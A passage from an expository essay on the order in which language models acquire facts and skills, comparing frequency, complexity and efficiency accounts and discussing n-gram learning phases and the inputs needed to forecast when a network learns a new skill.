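But the way the models were scored may explain the result. An attribute with 64 equally likely values carries 6 bits, and one with 4,096 carries 12. A model that has stored half the bits of each will guess the first correctly 1 time in 8 and the second 1 time in 64. Accuracy would therefore rise sooner on the simpler attribute even if the model stored both at the same relative rate. Guessing also raises accuracy when some values are more common than others. The small models scored about 7 per cent on the employer's city because 7 per cent of the answers were New York. Loss per bit of information would be a fairer measure.

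#### Does compression favour one rule?

Pan and colleagues explain their results by treating a language model as a compressor of text. In their theory, a model learns syntax first and then facts in order of frequency. The mathematics does not support interpreting this sequence as complexity order followed by frequency order, although it sounds like that.

In the part about data, they bound the excess loss per sentence after N sentences by a sum of two terms, apart from logarithmic factors:

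(facts) d × N^(a−1) + (syntax) D/N

Here d is the number of parameters that describe one fact, and D is the number that describe all of syntax. The frequencies of the facts fall as k^(−1/a), where a is a constant between 0 and 1.

The syntax term falls faster because D is finite and every sentence uses syntax, so the loss from learning it is spread over all N sentences, while new facts keep turning up. The syntax term falls faster however large D is, so syntax doesn't have to be simple. If d = 10, D = 1,000,000 and a = 0.714, the syntax term is larger up to about 10 million sentences, and the fact term is larger after that. The theorem describes how fast each part of the loss falls, which is a weaker claim than saying that syntax is learned before facts.

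In the quantization model's notation, a = 1/(α+1), so the facts term falls as N^(−α/(α+1)), with the same exponent as in that model.

The part about model size, in which the error on each fact falls exponentially with memory, contains the ratio itself. Write the error on fact k as A_k × B_k^(−m) for m bits of memory. The first small amount of memory then lowers the average loss at a rate of

p_k × A_k × ln B_k

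per bit. The best allocation gives memory to a fact only if this rate is above a cutoff that is the same for all facts. That is efficiency order at the margin: frequency times the loss saved per unit of capacity.

Pan and colleagues also assume that A_k and B_k stay between fixed limits while p_k keeps falling down the list, so A_k and B_k can change the order only among facts of similar frequency. The compression account therefore supports ordering facts by the ratio, which frequency order approximates over a long list.

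### Words and word sequences in language models

Chang and Bergen (2022) used a method from research on children to estimate when language models acquired more than 600 common words. Word frequency mattered far more for the models than it does for children. Like children, the models were also slower to learn words that tended to occur in long utterances. Both effects fit the idea that frequency and difficulty both affect when a word is learned, but the study relied on ordinary text, so it couldn't vary one while holding the other fixed.

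*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) examines individual tokens in context instead of words. It finds that n-gram probability, context length and part of speech, among other features, help predict when and how stably a model learns to predict a token. In five training runs of a small GPT-2 model, the predictions came to resemble unigram probabilities first, then bigram probabilities, and so on up to at least 5-grams.

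*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) used artificial text to look for the same sequence. The researchers counted unigrams and bigrams in the training data of the Pythia models, then generated random text that matched those counts and had no other structure. They measured the loss on this text at checkpoints during training, for models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. A model that relies on bigrams should have a low loss on bigram text, and that loss should rise once the model starts using the structure of real sentences.

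The most extensive evidence comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), which compared the probabilities that 1,418 saved models gave to words with those words' n-gram probabilities. The correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, then the correlation with bigram probabilities, and so on. Each correlation fell after its peak, and fell further in larger models. The sequence was the same in transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV.

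This regularity doesn't favour either rule, for the reason shown in the 1,000-token example. Michaelov and colleagues have the same difficulty separating the effects of their predictors. They found that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning to the context together explain up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions. However, one of their similarity measures has a correlation of nearly 0.7 with word frequency, so its apparent effect may be partly due to frequency.

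A better test would compare particular n-grams, because averages over thousands of words can't show whether a model learns common n-grams first or short ones. For example, "of the" is far more common than most single words. A model that learns common n-grams first should learn to expect "the" after "of" before it learns how common a rare word is, while a model that learns short n-grams first should do the reverse.

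It isn't clear which statistics count as simple. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar. The models learned the most abstract, global statistics first and relatively local dependencies later. They overgeneralised from the start, and these errors gradually decreased. This is complexity order if simple means abstract, but closer to the opposite if simple means depending on nearby tokens. Estimating λ before looking at the order would prevent researchers from choosing the definition that fits the result.

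### What a forecast needs

Suppose a network learned a skill after 400,000 examples, and 1 example in 1,000 uses that skill. A forecaster wants to know when the network will learn another skill that 1 example in 5,000 uses, assuming the network has spare capacity.

Under frequency order with a fixed threshold, the second skill should need 400 relevant examples, as the first did, and so should arrive at 2 million total examples. Under efficiency order, the forecast also depends on λ/Δ. If both skills have the same value, the second should arrive at about 2.3 million, slightly later because of the logarithm in the free energy. If the second skill's λ/Δ is three times as large, it should arrive at about 7.4 million. Complexity order predicts only that the second skill will arrive after every simpler one.

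These are the inputs, and how far a forecaster can measure them before the network has the skill:

| Input | Needed for | Measurement in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Use frequency (p) | Frequency and efficiency order | Possible, but hard for abilities |
| Gain per use (Δ) | Efficiency order | An upper limit is easy |
| Complexity (λ) | Complexity and efficiency order | Not from the network itself |
| Components already learned | Order by prerequisite | Possible with separate tests |
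| Difficulty of the search | Order in training steps | Possible with trial runs |

Frequency is easiest to measure when the skill is tied to particular words. Michaelov and colleagues used a search index that counts any sequence of words in a training corpus. A fact can appear in many wordings, so Gu and colleagues used page views instead. For an ability such as spotting a flawed argument, researchers would have to decide what counts as a use and build a classifier to detect it.

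Researchers can also estimate the overall distribution of frequencies without counting anything. By comparing scaling exponents on web text with those on invented biographies, Pan and colleagues infer that the frequencies of facts in one large web corpus fall with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5, which corresponds to an α of 0.35 to 0.5. But the parity experiments showed that loss exponents can be a misleading guide to frequencies, and the distribution doesn't reveal which skill a network will learn next.

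The gain is partly predictable. Loss can't fall below zero, so the network's current loss on the relevant examples is the most it can gain on them. Comparing that loss with the loss of a stronger model that already has the skill gives a better estimate.

The main obstacle is measuring complexity, because estimates of λ, including the newest ones, start from parameters that already solve the task. *Interpreting Complexity* measures complexity for single inputs by running the usual estimator and tracking the loss on each input separately. In a digit classifier trained with 10 per cent of its labels deliberately wrong, the mislabelled images had much higher values than the others, as expected for examples that the network has to memorise one by one. The values didn't simply follow the initial loss. The method takes only about 30 seconds on a laptop for 3,000 images, but it needs a network that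 has already learned them.

A forecaster could take the estimate from another model that has the skill, though λ depends on the architecture. It may be easier to use the order in which that model learned its skills. From step 80 onwards, the word predictions of Michaelov and colleagues' three types of network had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another at the same step. Using the learning order doesn't need any theory, but it doesn't work for a skill that no model has learned yet.

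For facts, it is already possible to forecast over model size. Gu and colleagues' formula for how the critical frequency falls with model size needs only α, which can be estimated from small models. Its predictions were close enough to their measurements for a rough forecast. Extrapolating accuracy from small models would work much worse, because a model below the threshold scores almost nothing, however close it is.

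For other skills, a trial run may be the best substitute for λ. The forecaster would train a copy of the current network on examples of the missing skill and count how many it needs to learn the skill. This count measures how difficult the skill is given what the network already knows, including any components of the skill, and it includes the examples used during the search. A forecast based on the trial would probably be too early for a rare skill in a small network, because the skill doesn't compete with the rest of the data for capacity during the trial.
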